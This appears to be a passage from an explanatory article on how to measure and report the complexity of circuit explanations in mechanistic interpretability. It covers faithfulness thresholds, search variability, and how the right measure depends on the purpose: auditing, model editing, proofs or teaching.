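The change cuts the number of fine-grained edges by a third and raises the number of coarse ones by half. It also reduces the bits, the roles and the depth, but makes the program longer. A researcher could therefore make either design look simpler by choosing a respectable measure that favors it. Which design people would find easier is an open question. The two-head version has fewer steps, but it would need another head for each new kind of quote, so the original might be easier to extend to a language with many kinds.

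### What to report

Researchers can't avoid these choices, but they can state them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether changes inside it have the expected effect while changes outside it don't, and whether any parts are unnecessary. It wants the tolerances set in advance, which stops people from choosing whichever threshold makes their circuit look best. A paper that reports the complexity of a circuit explanation should include:

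- **The unit.** What counts as a node and an edge, and whether the count includes duplicates and separate token positions.
- **The threshold.** The level of faithfulness, and preferably the whole curve.
- **The faithfulness test.** The prompts, the ablation method, the strength of any attack, and how large a circuit the same search finds for a nonsense task or a randomised network.
- **The search.** How much the circuit and its score vary between repeated searches, and what "minimal" means. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a circuit that can't lose any single part from the smallest circuit that works.
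- **The code or language.** For bits, what the receiver already has. For programs, the library of primitives and the size of any matrices.
- **The intended reader.** What they already know, and what they want to do with the explanation.

The last item should decide which measure comes first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation can be correct only relative to a purpose, but that once researchers fix the purpose and the test, there is an objective answer to which explanation does best.

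The main danger in auditing is that the explanation leaves something out. An auditor should therefore start with high faithfulness and a strong attack, and only then measure the explanation's length. Description length suits this purpose because it can include the length of the corrections for the explanation's mistakes. In Elimadi's comparison, an auditor would care about the 16,000 edges at 95 per cent rather than the 512 edges at 70 per cent.

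Someone who wants to edit a model needs to know what else will change. The number of edges attached to a circuit's components is a rough guide, and the off-target effects of a trial edit are a better one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes an edit that made the model more likely to write "o" after an emoticon's first character, by changing a subcomponent that helps to predict emoticons. The paper compares this edit with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights. An add-on trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. An add-on trained on 947 examples disturbed both less, so understanding the subcomponent was most useful when there were few examples.

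When the goal is a proof, the relevant score is the proof's length together with the bound it guarantees. A short program or a small number of roles may help someone find the proof, but neither guarantees anything by itself.

For teaching, the number of new concepts and the amount to remember at each step are probably the best guides, and forward simulation with real learners is the best test. A teacher can also accept a less faithful explanation than an auditor can. "Find the opening quote, copy its type" is a good first explanation of the string-closing circuit, as long as students know it leaves out how the model does either step.
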